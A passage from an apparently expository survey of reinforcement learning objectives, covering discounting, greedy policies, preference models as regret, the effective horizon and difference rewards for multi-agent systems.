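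Removing the discount entirely causes other problems. With γ below 1, each round of the standard update shrinks the largest error in the value function by at least the factor γ, which is why the estimates converge. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that the corresponding update for average reward does not shrink errors in this way, so its convergence theory is weaker. The average can also jump when the policy barely changes. For example, a robot might earn 1 per minute on an upper floor and nothing after falling down the stairs, which it can't climb. Its average reward is 1 if it never falls, but 0 if its policy gives it any chance of falling each minute, however small.

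The best defence of discounting separates the γ in the goal from the γ in the algorithm. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, fix an evaluation discount γₑ, which expresses what the designer wants, and let the algorithm train with a lower γ. For a standard learning rule, they proved that this is the same as training with γₑ, with rewards and learning rate rescaled, plus a penalty of λV(s)², where

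λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

The penalty pulls value estimates towards zero, so a few lucky observations do less damage. In 1,000 randomly generated problems on a four-by-four grid, training with a lower γ considerably reduced the error in value estimates for γₑ = 0.99 when data was scarce. The benefit was larger when the data covered all states evenly and when the learner moved slowly between regions of the grid. An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters helped about as much in these small problems, so a designer can often get the same protection from noise without shortening the horizon.

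More data removes the noise but not the error caused by too short a horizon. Denis argues, against the regularisation argument, that unlimited samples reliably lead to the wrong policy if the training γ is below the threshold. A low γ is therefore a poor choice for a system that will run for years, though it is reasonable for a learner with little experience.

Designers of language models mostly avoid the issue, because every response ends. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. Often the only reward is for a correct answer at the end, and a lower γ would shrink that reward more for longer responses. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) would earn only 37% of the full reward. For models that act over many steps, *Learning to Explore* (2026) tested values of γ from 0.5 to 1. Higher values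 led to more steps before the final decision, and values near 1 led to needless exploration. The paper uses 0.9 to balance performance against running cost, so its γ adds a preference for brevity that is not part of the reward.

### Learning over several horizons at once

If no single γ suits every stage of training, a learner can keep several value functions, each with its own discount factor, and combine them when it acts. Two papers from 2026 use this approach. Both describe a discount factor by its horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, either as a number or simply as short or long. People often call this number the "effective horizon", but the computer scientist Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues use that term for a different quantity.

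Samiei and colleagues first tested a learner on a grid with different horizons. Horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best for collecting 40 scattered items. A horizon of 128 steps worked best in a task with small rewards in each of four rooms and a large prize that disappeared after a time limit. They then trained value functions for ten discount factors, along with a small network that weights them according to the current state. Over three tasks in succession, the combined learner scored between 36 and 40 out of 40, about as well as the best single discount factor for each task. It collected the disappearing prize, worth 36 points, in all ten runs. Its choice of horizon was less reliable, because in five of those runs it gave most weight to discount factors that did worse on their own.

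Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, set the weights by a fixed rule instead. The rule shifts weight to the long horizons when the value functions clearly favour one action, and relies on the short ones when the actions look equally good. They compared the method with a demanding baseline of standard algorithms, with γ picked afterwards for best performance. Averaged over training, their learner needed 6.0% fewer steps than the best of these on a task where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, and 2.1% fewer on swinging up a two-part pendulum. On most of the other six tasks, at least one fixed γ did as well or better.

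These methods can save a designer from searching for a good training γ, but the designer still needs an objective for judging which mixture is good. Samiei and colleagues train the weights towards the undiscounted return, and Albelaihi and Altahhan judge performance on most tasks by the number of steps taken to finish. An owner still has to decide how to compare listening today with listening in six months, because a mixture of horizons doesn't provide that answer.

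### Goals without a deadline

Some goals have no horizon. In linear temporal logic, the formal language introduced earlier, F means "eventually" and G means "always". Yang and colleagues use these operators to express three standard control problems: F goal (the car eventually reaches the hilltop), G up (the pole always stays upright) and F G up (the pendulum eventually swings up and then stays up for ever). The learner should maximise the probability that the whole run satisfies the formula.

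Discounted rewards poorly represent the goal of eventually reaching a target. A reward of 1 for reaching the target at step k is worth γᵏ, so discounting favors speed as well as success. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 steps but leaves the learner stuck half the time, while a safe road takes 100 steps and always works. At γ = 0.99, the shortcut is worth 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.45 and the safe road 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the learner takes the shortcut and halves its chance of arriving. With γ above about 0.992, it would choose the safe road, but a long enough safe road would make it prefer the shortcut again. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no general translation of "eventually reach the target" into discounted rewards preserves even nearly optimal policies.

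A learner could work with the formula directly, but then it loses the guarantee that discounting provides. The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. After a finite number of steps N, the learner must return a policy within a tolerance ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, because the learner isn't given them.

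The two buttons from the first section show why this standard cannot be met. In environment A, only the left button can lead to the safe state, with probability p per press, and environment B swaps the buttons' roles. The goal is to reach the safe state eventually. Yang and colleagues argue as follows.

1. The learner can tell A from B only by seeing one of the decisive transitions. As before, the chance of this in N presses is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is still only about 9.5% for p of one in a million and N of 100,000.
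2. If it sees none, its records look the same in both environments, so it has to choose its policy in the same way in both.
3. No policy is good in both. Always pressing the correct button reaches the safe state with certainty, however small p is, and always pressing the wrong one never does. Without a decisive observation, the learner therefore has at most an even chance of returning a nearly optimal policy in at least one of the environments.
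4. Its overall chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, it needs N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1 and p of one in a million, the last formula requires about 1.6 million presses. For p of one in a billion, it requires about 1.6 billion, and no finite N is enough for every p. To prove the theorem in the first section for the whole language, Yang and colleagues construct a pair of environments with the same structure as the two buttons for every formula that no fixed number of steps can decide. They also ran several published algorithms on the button problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

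A finite deadline removes the difficulty because it makes rare events matter less. If the learner must reach the safe state within 1,000 presses and p is one in a million, even the correct button succeeds only about 0.1% of the time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. Discounting has the same effect. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that a goal is PAC-learnable, in terms of the number of samples, if for every tolerance there is a number of steps after which nothing can change the score by more than that tolerance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the return is at most 100, and everything after step 459 adds less than 1 to it. "Eventually" has no such cut-off, because a run that has failed for a million steps may still succeed. The average reward has none either, because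 no finite stretch of experience can change it. Discounted goals are learnable because they give almost no weight to the distant future, which is the part a designer with a long-term goal cares about.

Another solution is to assume something about the environment. If an engineer knows that no possible transition has a probability below one in ten thousand, about 16,000 presses are enough in the button example for δ = 0.1. Knowing how long the system takes to settle into a steady pattern can serve the same purpose. An engineer could plausibly know these things about a machine with documented failure rates, but is much less likely to know them about the behaviour of millions of users.

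The designer can also accept a weaker guarantee. Some algorithms return a policy with the best bound they can prove on its shortfall, but that bound may be too loose to be useful. Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm instead works in stages. At stage k, it assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets both its tolerance and its failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum is one in a million, the assumption becomes correct at stage 20. Eventually the tolerance falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1. From some stage onwards the algorithm therefore always returns an optimal policy, but an observer who doesn't know the smallest transition probability or the gap between policies can't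 tell whether it has reached that stage.

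## What a greedy policy optimises

A greedy policy always takes the action that scores highest now, so what it optimises depends on the score. Researchers use "greedy" in three ways, which the podcast banner example can illustrate. In the first section's table, the celebrity interview brought more listening today, but the history series brought more in the long run.

A policy that is greedy on the immediate reward picks the interview. It maximises r(s, a) at every step, which is the same as maximising the return with γ = 0.

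A policy that is greedy on Q picks the history series, because Q includes later listening. If Q is the value function of a policy π, the greedy choice is the best single step assuming π chooses every later action. Acting greedily on Q∗ gives the best return overall, but a learner usually has only an estimate of Q∗.

"Greedy" can also describe a learner that exploits without exploring, meaning that it always takes the action that looks best on the data so far and never tries another just to learn more. Suppose show A pleases 30% of listeners and show B 60%, and a greedy app tries each on one listener. There is a 12% chance that A succeeds and B fails. B's average would then be zero, while A's could never fall to zero, so the app would show A for ever. This sense concerns how the learner gathers data, so it can apply even if the learner's scores cover the next six months.

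### When the immediate reward is enough

A greedy policy, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, usually serves a long-term goal badly. But Knox and colleagues proved that it is always optimal if the highest available reward in every state is exactly zero.

1. No reward is above zero, so no return can be either. Hence V∗(s) ≤ 0 in every state.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of zero. A policy that always takes such an action has a return of zero, so V∗(s) ≥ 0.
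3. Therefore V∗(s) = 0 in every state. Writing s′ for the next state, Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V∗(s′)] = r(s, a).

The reward and Q∗ are the same function, so they rank the actions identically. The discount factor multiplies zero, so its value makes no difference.

The optimal advantage meets this condition by definition, since the best action in every state has an optimal advantage of zero. If the designer of the podcast app used it as the reward, the interview would receive −280 and the history series 0, so a learner that maximised only today's reward would choose correctly. Potential-based shaping, a standard way of adding intermediate rewards, produces the same reward when the designer uses V∗ as the potential.

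However, computing the optimal advantage requires Q∗, and anyone who has Q∗ has already solved the problem. Someone still has to account for long-term consequences, but the person who supplies the reward can do this instead of the learner.

### Preferences as judgements of regret

Human raters could be the people who look ahead. In preference-based training, a rater sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. The designer then fits a function g to many such choices, using the formula

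P(rater prefers segment 1) = logistic(sum of g over segment 1 − sum of g over segment 2)

The logistic function turns a difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%.

Most researchers have taken g to be the reward, which means that raters add up the reward within each segment. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return and propose that raters instead judge by regret, the expected return lost through the choices in a segment. Regret is the negative of the summed optimal advantages, so under this model g is the optimal advantage.

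The two models can give very different predictions. In one example from the paper, every step has a reward of −1 and both segments last two steps, so each has a partial return of −2. One segment is optimal and has no regret. The other has a regret of 4, as it would if both steps led directly away from the goal, since each step would waste one move and require another to undo it. The partial-return model predicts that raters will split evenly, while the regret model predicts that about 98% will prefer the optimal segment. Knox and colleagues had earlier found that the regret model better fitted a set of real human preferences.

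The formula is the same under both models, so fitting produces the same g. If raters judge by regret, g is an estimate of the optimal advantage, even if engineers think it is a reward.

Knox and colleagues use this to reinterpret the training of chatbots such as the original ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow. An answer can affect everything the user writes afterwards, but the training treated each answer as a bandit problem, a problem with only one step. This amounts to setting γ to 0, which is hard to justify if g is a reward, because a learner should add up rewards over the whole conversation. If g is the optimal advantage, picking the answer with the highest g is correct at every turn, without any assumption about γ. The code is the same either way. The chatbot builds each answer from many tokens, but in this analysis the whole answer is one action, and generating the tokens is a way of searching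 for a good one.

On this reading, one-step training could serve a long-term goal, but only to the extent that raters can foresee an answer's consequences. If they prefer flattering advice, as in the first section's marriage example, g will measure how flattering a reply is. Knox and colleagues say that the regret model doesn't describe all human preferences. Designers can also rely on human foresight deliberately, as in myopic training with approval, where the only reward for an action is a person's judgement of it.

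### Errors that create endless loops

A learned estimate g of the optimal advantage will rarely have a maximum of exactly zero in every state. This doesn't affect a policy that picks the action with the highest g, since raising all the scores in a state by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. It does matter if the designer treats g as a reward and trains a learner to maximise its sum.

Suppose a robot should drive to a charging station, but g gives 0.1 for moving from one cell to its neighbour and 0.1 for moving back. Without discounting, the robot can collect 0.2 per round trip forever, so it never goes to the station. If every loop has a negative total, the robot will end its task even when it should carry on indefinitely. The preference data can't determine which of these happens, because adding a constant to g everywhere changes the total of every loop but not the predicted preference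 between two segments of equal length.

Knox and colleagues used the total reward of the best loop and whether the task should end to predict which method would do better. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, and the prediction was correct in 73 of those. The grid worlds seem to be the same 90 that suggested the hypothesis, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new ones would be.

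The designer can remove the problem by subtracting the highest g in each state from all the scores in that state. With this correction, the two methods performed identically in all 90 grid worlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because if raters were judging by partial return, the subtraction could change which policy is best. They suggest instead adding segments that continue after the task has ended, with no reward for the extra steps. This moved the maxima closer to zero, but not all the way.

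Treating g as a reward had one benefit. In 100 grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from g than from the true reward, because g already contains information about the future. But a learner that has g can skip this training and pick the action with the highest g.

### Improving on an existing policy

The policy improvement theorem gives a more general guarantee for greedy choice on Q. For any policy π, let π′ be the policy that picks the action with the highest Q under π in every state. Then π′ has at least as high a return as π from every state. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) gives a short proof, described in words below.

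The highest Q in a state is at least as large as the average Q of the actions that π would take there, and this average is V under π. So taking the greedy action once and then returning to π is at least as good as following π throughout. The same argument applies in the next state, so taking two greedy actions and then returning to π is at least as good as taking one. Repeating the argument indefinitely shows that π′, which always takes the greedy action, is at least as good as π.

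Spotify's recommender uses one round of this improvement, since it picks the item with the highest Q under the existing policy. A designer can repeat the process by calculating Q for the new policy and acting greedily on the new Q. According to *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each round gives a better policy unless the current one is already optimal. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so repeating the process eventually reaches an optimal one.

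One round of greedy improvement may not be enough to reach the optimal policy. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) gives the example of an operator who chooses each period whether to keep or replace an engine with low or high mileage. The starting policy chooses by coin toss. The greedy policy based on its Q-values always keeps the engine, even at high mileage. A second round gives the optimal policy, which keeps the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage. The first round makes the wrong choice at high mileage because its Q-values are calculated as if coin tosses will decide every later action.

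### How errors in the value function add up

The theorem assumes that Q is exact. Satinder Singh and Richard Yee published a bound in 1994 on how much a greedy policy can lose when its values are wrong, and Rawat gives a full proof. Suppose a learner has an estimate of V∗ that is never wrong by more than e. It looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Its return then falls short of the optimal return by at most

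2γe/(1 − γ)

At each decision, the learner may overestimate by e the value of the state its chosen action leads to, and underestimate by e the value of the state the best action leads to. The next state's value is discounted by γ, so the chosen action can be worse than the best by up to 2γe. If the learner makes such a mistake at every step, the total loss is 2γe(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γe/(1 − γ), which is the bound. If the errors are in Q∗ instead of V∗, the chosen action can be worse by up to 2e at each decision, and the total loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ).

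The bound is 18e at γ = 0.9, 198e at 0.99 and 1,998e at 0.999. A two-state example reaches this bound. In the first state, a learner can stay and receive a reward of −2γe at each step, or move with zero reward to a second state where all further rewards are zero. Both states have a true value of zero. Suppose the learner overrates the first state by e and underrates the second by e. Staying then appears to be worth −2γe + γe = −γe, and leaving also appears to be worth −γe. If the learner breaks the tie by staying, it receives −2γe at every step forever. At γ = 0.99 and e = 1, it loses 1.98 per step, for a discounted total of 198.

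In that example, every error pushes the learner in the wrong direction at every step. Real errors often don't change the decision. The history series leads the interview by 280 minutes, so the recommender still ranks them correctly if each estimate is wrong by less than 140. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound adds no information once e is above about 0.5. It still shows how a long horizon makes greedy choice more sensitive to errors, because a learner can repeat the same mistake for longer before discounting makes it irrelevant.

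### Acting greedily on the values of random behaviour

The policy improvement theorem guarantees that one greedy step improves a policy, but not that the new policy is optimal. In many common test environments, one greedy step from completely random behaviour does produce an optimal policy. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) showed this in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* by listing every state of 155 environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games, and 33 grid worlds. Some had tens of millions of states.

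They used these lists to calculate the exact Q of the random policy, which chooses every action with equal probability. They then checked whether acting greedily on this Q was optimal, and whether PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps.

| Acting greedily on the random policy's Q | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
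| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function was optimal in 104 environments, about two thirds of the total. PPO succeeded in 77% of these and 29% of the others.

The Q-values of a random policy can be informative because a good move often leaves more ways to succeed, so even a player who acts at random afterwards does better. They are misleading when only a few sequences of actions lead to a large reward. Suppose going left gives an immediate reward of 1, while going right leads to three successive choices between two doors, with a reward of 5 for choosing the correct door every time. A random player who goes right gets the reward one time in eight, so going right has a Q-value of 0.625 under the random policy. A policy that is greedy on these Q-values goes left, although a player who knows the correct doors would get 5 by going right.

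Looking slightly further ahead solves this case. If the learner tries both options at the first door and acts randomly only afterwards, the better option wins one time in four. It is then worth 1.25, which is more than 1. Laidlaw and colleagues built an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) on this idea. At each step of the task, it does the following:

1. It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, and after each sequence acts randomly until the end of the task.
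2. It repeats this m times for each sequence and averages the total reward.
3. It takes the first action of the best sequence, fixes it permanently and moves on to the next step.

If the task lasts T steps and there are A actions, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience. Let m(k) be the smallest m at which the algorithm has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy, or infinity if no m is enough. The effective horizon is

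H = min over k of [k + log_A m(k)]

so the total experience needed is T² multiplied by A to the power H. For example, if there are four actions, k = 1 is the best choice and 64 repetitions are enough, then H = 1 + log₄ 64 = 4. The algorithm needs as much experience as it would to try every sequence of four actions once. This effective horizon therefore measures how hard a task is to learn, whereas 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead the objective looks.

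A late reward can still give a small H, and so be easy to learn from, if it rises with each good decision. If every correct action earns 1 point, H is small and hardly grows with the length of the task. It stays just as small if the learner receives all the points together at the end, because GORP always plays to the end before it compares actions. But if only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, H is about equal to the length of the task, because random behaviour almost never finds that sequence.

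Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that the effective horizon H is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway. A task of this size would need about 10²⁵ steps of experience in the worst case, but PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The estimate based on the effective horizon is about 180 million, which is more than a hundred times too high but much closer than the worst-case figure. Across the 95 environments that PPO solved, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experience PPO needed, compared with at most 0.69 for earlier theoretical bounds. The estimate was typically off by a factor of about 30.

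The study covered only deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, and none had more than 18 actions or 200 steps. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. Acting greedily on the random policy's Q still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the environments. GORP itself solved only 26 of the 155, because it memorises a fixed sequence of actions. A version that used a neural network to estimate Q solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN.

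Both studies used games and grid worlds that a computer can restart thousands of times. A hospital can't treat patients at random for five years to see which first treatment led to the best results. The studies also judged the algorithms by the games' own rewards, so their results don't show whether a reward matches a target objective.

### Why one greedy step can solve a maths problem

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is optimal for any task that meets three conditions. Each action has only one possible result, different choices never lead to the same state, and the only reward comes at the end and is either zero or a fixed positive amount. Training a language model on maths problems meets these conditions, since each token extends the text in a predictable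 way and a checker marks the final answer right or wrong.

If a right answer earns 1, Q under the random policy is the probability that a random continuation will end in a right answer. This is positive whenever a right answer is still reachable, and zero otherwise. If the problem has a solution, the highest Q at the first step is positive, so the greedy action keeps a solution within reach. The same is true at every later step, so the text ends in a right answer. This argument doesn't apply to the three-door example, which has prizes of two different sizes, so greedy choice can settle for the smaller one.

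Estimating these probabilities from random tokens is impractical because random text almost never solves a maths problem. ROVER, the algorithm from He et al., therefore samples text from the language model and uses the model's probabilities to approximate the Q-values. It chooses tokens partly at random, favouring those with higher Q-values. In a toy task with four correct strings, purely greedy choice always produced the same one, while partly random choice found all four.

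With an eight-billion-parameter model, ROVER averaged 48.4% across seven benchmarks, six of them in mathematics, compared with 41.1% for the best established method. This is good evidence that the algorithm works but only indirect evidence for the theorem, because the approximations could account for some of the gain.

### Exploration from a purely exploiting objective

A learner that only exploits can get stuck on an inferior action, as the podcast app did with show A. Designers usually prevent this by making the learner sometimes act at random, or by adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Rentschler and Roberts (2025) argue in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* that a learner can come to explore without either. They expected three conditions to be necessary: the task repeats, the learner remembers earlier attempts, and training credits an action with rewards from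 later attempts.

A small calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a learner has ten pulls on two slot machines. One is known to pay 0.6 per pull on average. The other is equally likely to pay 1 every time or nothing every time. For a single pull, the known machine is better, by 0.6 to 0.5. Over ten pulls, the known machine pays 6 on average, while trying the unknown machine first pays 7.7, because the learner can stay with it if it pays and switch if it doesn't. If Q covers all ten pulls and the learner can remember the result of the first, then trying the unknown machine first has the higher Q, and a policy that is greedy on Q will explore.

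Rentschler and Roberts tested the idea by training a three-billion-parameter language model to predict the value of each action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. The model always took the action with the highest predicted value. One task had three slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The other was a grid with holes and a goal, where reaching the goal faster earned more. Each task stayed the same for a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it. The scores below run from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for a player who already knows the task.

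| Average number of episodes before the task changes | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

On the slot machines with 30 episodes, the model scored higher than two standard exploration methods. One of them, Thompson sampling, scored 0.61. It draws a plausible value for each action based on the results so far and takes the action with the highest drawn value, so it sometimes takes actions whose value is still uncertain.

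Cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 also reduced the score on the slot machines from 0.70 to −0.05. In the grid, where episodes are longer, the score had already fallen to 0.12 at 256 tokens.

These results show that exploration increases reward only when a task repeats and the learner can remember it. They are weaker evidence of whether the learner explores, because Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by the reward it brought. If the task changes after every episode, even a learner that explores thoroughly will score about zero.

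The third condition was not necessary for the slot machines. With the discount factor between episodes set to zero, the model learned to predict only the reward of the next pull, yet it did about as well as before. Its choices varied at first and became more consistent as it gathered experience. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that its predictions shift with the details of the record, as if it were drawing from a range of plausible rewards, which would resemble Thompson sampling, but they have no theory to establish this. In the grid, however, the longer horizon raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

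The learner also had help with exploration. It trained only on data from actions chosen uniformly at random, and before each test Rentschler and Roberts filled its memory with more random play. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on varied experience can explore a new task of the same kind, but not that a learner can collect its own training data without exploration. Even with this help, the learner never found the goal in some grid trials, and in others it found a goal early and stopped looking for a better route.

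## Local decisions and system-wide goals

The learners in the previous sections acted alone. In a road network or a team of robots, many learners act at once, and each one's actions affect the others' results. If every learner maximises its own measure of success, all of them can end up worse off.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, ask which reward each learner should receive so that the whole system does well when each pursues its own. They point out that a designer can choose each learner's entire goal, whereas a government managing an economy can only add taxes and penalties to the goals people already have.

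### Six drivers and a new road

The first section introduced Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every journey slower. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) gives a version with six drivers, small enough to follow one decision at a time.

The drivers can take a northern route, which has a narrow road followed by a wide one, or a southern route, which has a wide road followed by a narrow one. Each driver's travel time is 10x on a narrow road and 50 + x on a wide one, where x is the number of drivers on that road. With three drivers on each route, each driver's travel time is 30 + 53 = 83, and the total is 498.

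A new link then opens from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, with a cost of 10 + x. A northern driver who takes it has a cost of 30 on the first narrow road, 11 on the link and 40 as the fourth driver on the second narrow road, for a total of 81, which is 2 less than before. But this raises the cost for each of the three southern drivers by 10, and the total for all drivers rises to 524. One of the southern drivers can then lower their own cost by 1 by taking the link too.

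| Drivers on north, south and link | Cost on north | Cost on south | Cost via link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | 83 | 83 | – | 498 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 82 | 93 | 81 | 524 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 552 |

The last row is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver can shorten their trip by switching routes alone. A driver who left the link would have a travel time of 93, and a third driver who joined it would have a travel time of 103. Everyone's travel time is 9 higher than before the link opened. The link still helps in light traffic, where it cuts a lone driver's travel time from 61 to 31.

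A single learner that controls all the drivers can avoid the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025), one such learner assigned routes to the six drivers in turn and learned to leave the link unused. Central control is much harder in a city, because a thousand cars with four possible routes each can be assigned in 4¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. Designers therefore often give each car or router its own learner and must then choose each learner's reward.

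### Factored and learnable rewards

Wolpert and Tumer look for rewards with two properties. A reward is factored if any change that a learner makes on its own raises its reward exactly when the change raises the system's score. The drivers' own costs fail this test, because the first driver to use the link lowers their own cost by 2 but raises the total by 26. The six costs do add up to the system's total, so individual rewards can sum to the right quantity without being factored.

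A reward is learnable to the extent that it depends on the learner's own actions and not on those of other learners. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) measure this by dividing the reward's sensitivity to changes in the learner's own behaviour by its sensitivity to changes in the others' behaviour. If this ratio is low, a learner can't easily tell whether its own choice led to a good result.

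A selfish reward is often easy to learn from but not factored. A team reward, which gives every learner the system's score, is factored by definition but hard to learn from in a large system. The difference reward is meant to have both properties. For learner i, it is

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

where G is the system's score and G₋ᵢ is what the score would be with the learner's contribution removed. Nothing the learner does can change G₋ᵢ, so any change in its action alters Dᵢ and G by the same amount. This makes the reward factored. It is usually also more learnable than the team reward, because the subtraction cancels much of the effect of the other learners.

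The first driver to consider the link receives a score equal to the negative of the total cost. Without this driver, the total cost for the other five would be 393.

| Reward | Stay on the northern route | Take the link | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −83 | −81 | Link |
| Team | −498 | −524 | Stay |
| Difference | −498 + 393 = −105 | −524 + 393 = −131 | Stay |

The difference reward penalizes the driver for their own journey time and for the delay they cause to others. That delay rises from 22 if the driver stays to 50 if they take the link, which outweighs the 2 they would save. The reward would also undo the bad equilibrium. If both link drivers returned to the old routes, one after the other, the total would fall from 552 to 524 and then to 498, and each driver's reward would rise by the amount their own move took off the total.

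### Experiments with a crowded bar and a data network

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer compared the three rewards in a simulation of 168 people who each choose one night a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors scores x·e^(−x/6). The score peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors, because the bar is dull with fewer and crowded with more. The system's score is the sum over the seven nights. The selfish reward gives each person an equal share of the score for the night they chose.

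In a typical run, the average weekly score after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with the selfish reward. Selfish visitors always do better on an emptier night, so they spread out until every night has about 24 people and is overcrowded. With the difference reward, six people came on each of six nights and the other 132 came on the seventh. If one of the 132 moved to a night with six people, that night's score would fall from 2.21 to 2.18, so the move would earn a slightly negative reward, while staying on the packed night earns almost zero.

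The best arrangement by the designers' score leaves 132 of the 168 people in a packed bar. A difference reward can't correct a score that doesn't measure how the benefits are shared.

Learners with the team reward also reached the best arrangement eventually, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. In a version where only one night counted, they needed 1,250 weeks, five times as long. The researchers estimated that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari found a similar gap in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, where 20 learners each chose a bin for one item and the goal was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, 72% of runs with the difference reward were within one bin of the best result, compared with none of the runs with the team reward.

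Wolpert and Tumer also simulated data networks with 5 to 18 routers. Under shortest-path routing, each router sends its packets along the path that is cheapest for those packets. The learning routers instead chose the action with the highest estimated difference reward, based on the most similar past situation. On the network from the driving example, the average costs per packet were:

| Packets sent at a time | Shortest path, no link | Shortest path, with link | Difference reward, with link |
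|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 73.41 |

Wolpert and Tumer report that shortest-path routing cost up to 32% more per packet across all the networks (10.40 against 7.88), but their results include a gap of 41% (8.35 against 5.93).

However, Wolpert and Tumer let a version of the routers with full knowledge of the network's traffic make about half of the decisions, to imitate a better learning algorithm. Without that version, the learning routers did about as well as shortest-path routing on the network above, and worse on a larger one. The experiments therefore support the choice of reward more strongly than they support the simple learning method.

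### Why minimising the present cost can be greedy

A router that minimises the whole system's cost can still be greedy if it counts only the present cost. Wolpert and Tumer give an example with a single router, so there is no conflict between learners. At each step, the router sends one packet over link A or link B. The cost depends on recent traffic, as it would if packets queued. If a share p of the last 1,000 packets went over A, the next packet costs p² on A and 1 − p on B.

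Always choosing the cheaper link keeps the two costs about equal. This happens when p² = 1 − p, or p ≈ 0.618. The average cost per packet is

p · p² + (1 − p) · (1 − p) = p³ + (1 − p)²

which is about 0.382 at that share. But the average is lowest at p ≈ 0.549, where it is about 0.369. Like the earlier objectives on the state distribution, this cost depends on the overall pattern of choices. Each packet on A makes A more expensive for the next 1,000 packets, and a router that compares only present costs ignores this. Allowing for small fluctuations in p, Wolpert and Tumer proved that the greedy rule costs at least 0.380 on average and a better rule at most 0.371.

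A difference reward has the same weakness if it covers only the present. To remove this weakness, the designer has to subtract everything the learner's action affects, including later costs. Wolpert and Tumer left out the effects on later traffic in their experiments so that routers could learn from each wave of packets immediately. As a result, their routers took account of one another but were still greedy over time.

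### Estimating a score that nobody observed

The total without one driver is easy to calculate in the six-driver example. In most real systems, the designer has to simulate or estimate what would have happened without a learner's contribution.

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested both approaches with eight simulated firefighting units (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft). The simulator can replay a step with one unit's firefighting action removed and all random events unchanged, so any difference in burning comes from that action. In one test, using new random events for each replay made the variance of this difference 934 times larger.

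The comparison used the same basic learning algorithm throughout. The burn score measures how long the cells on the map burned, so lower is better:

| Feedback to each unit | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Team reward | 26.6% |
| Contribution estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

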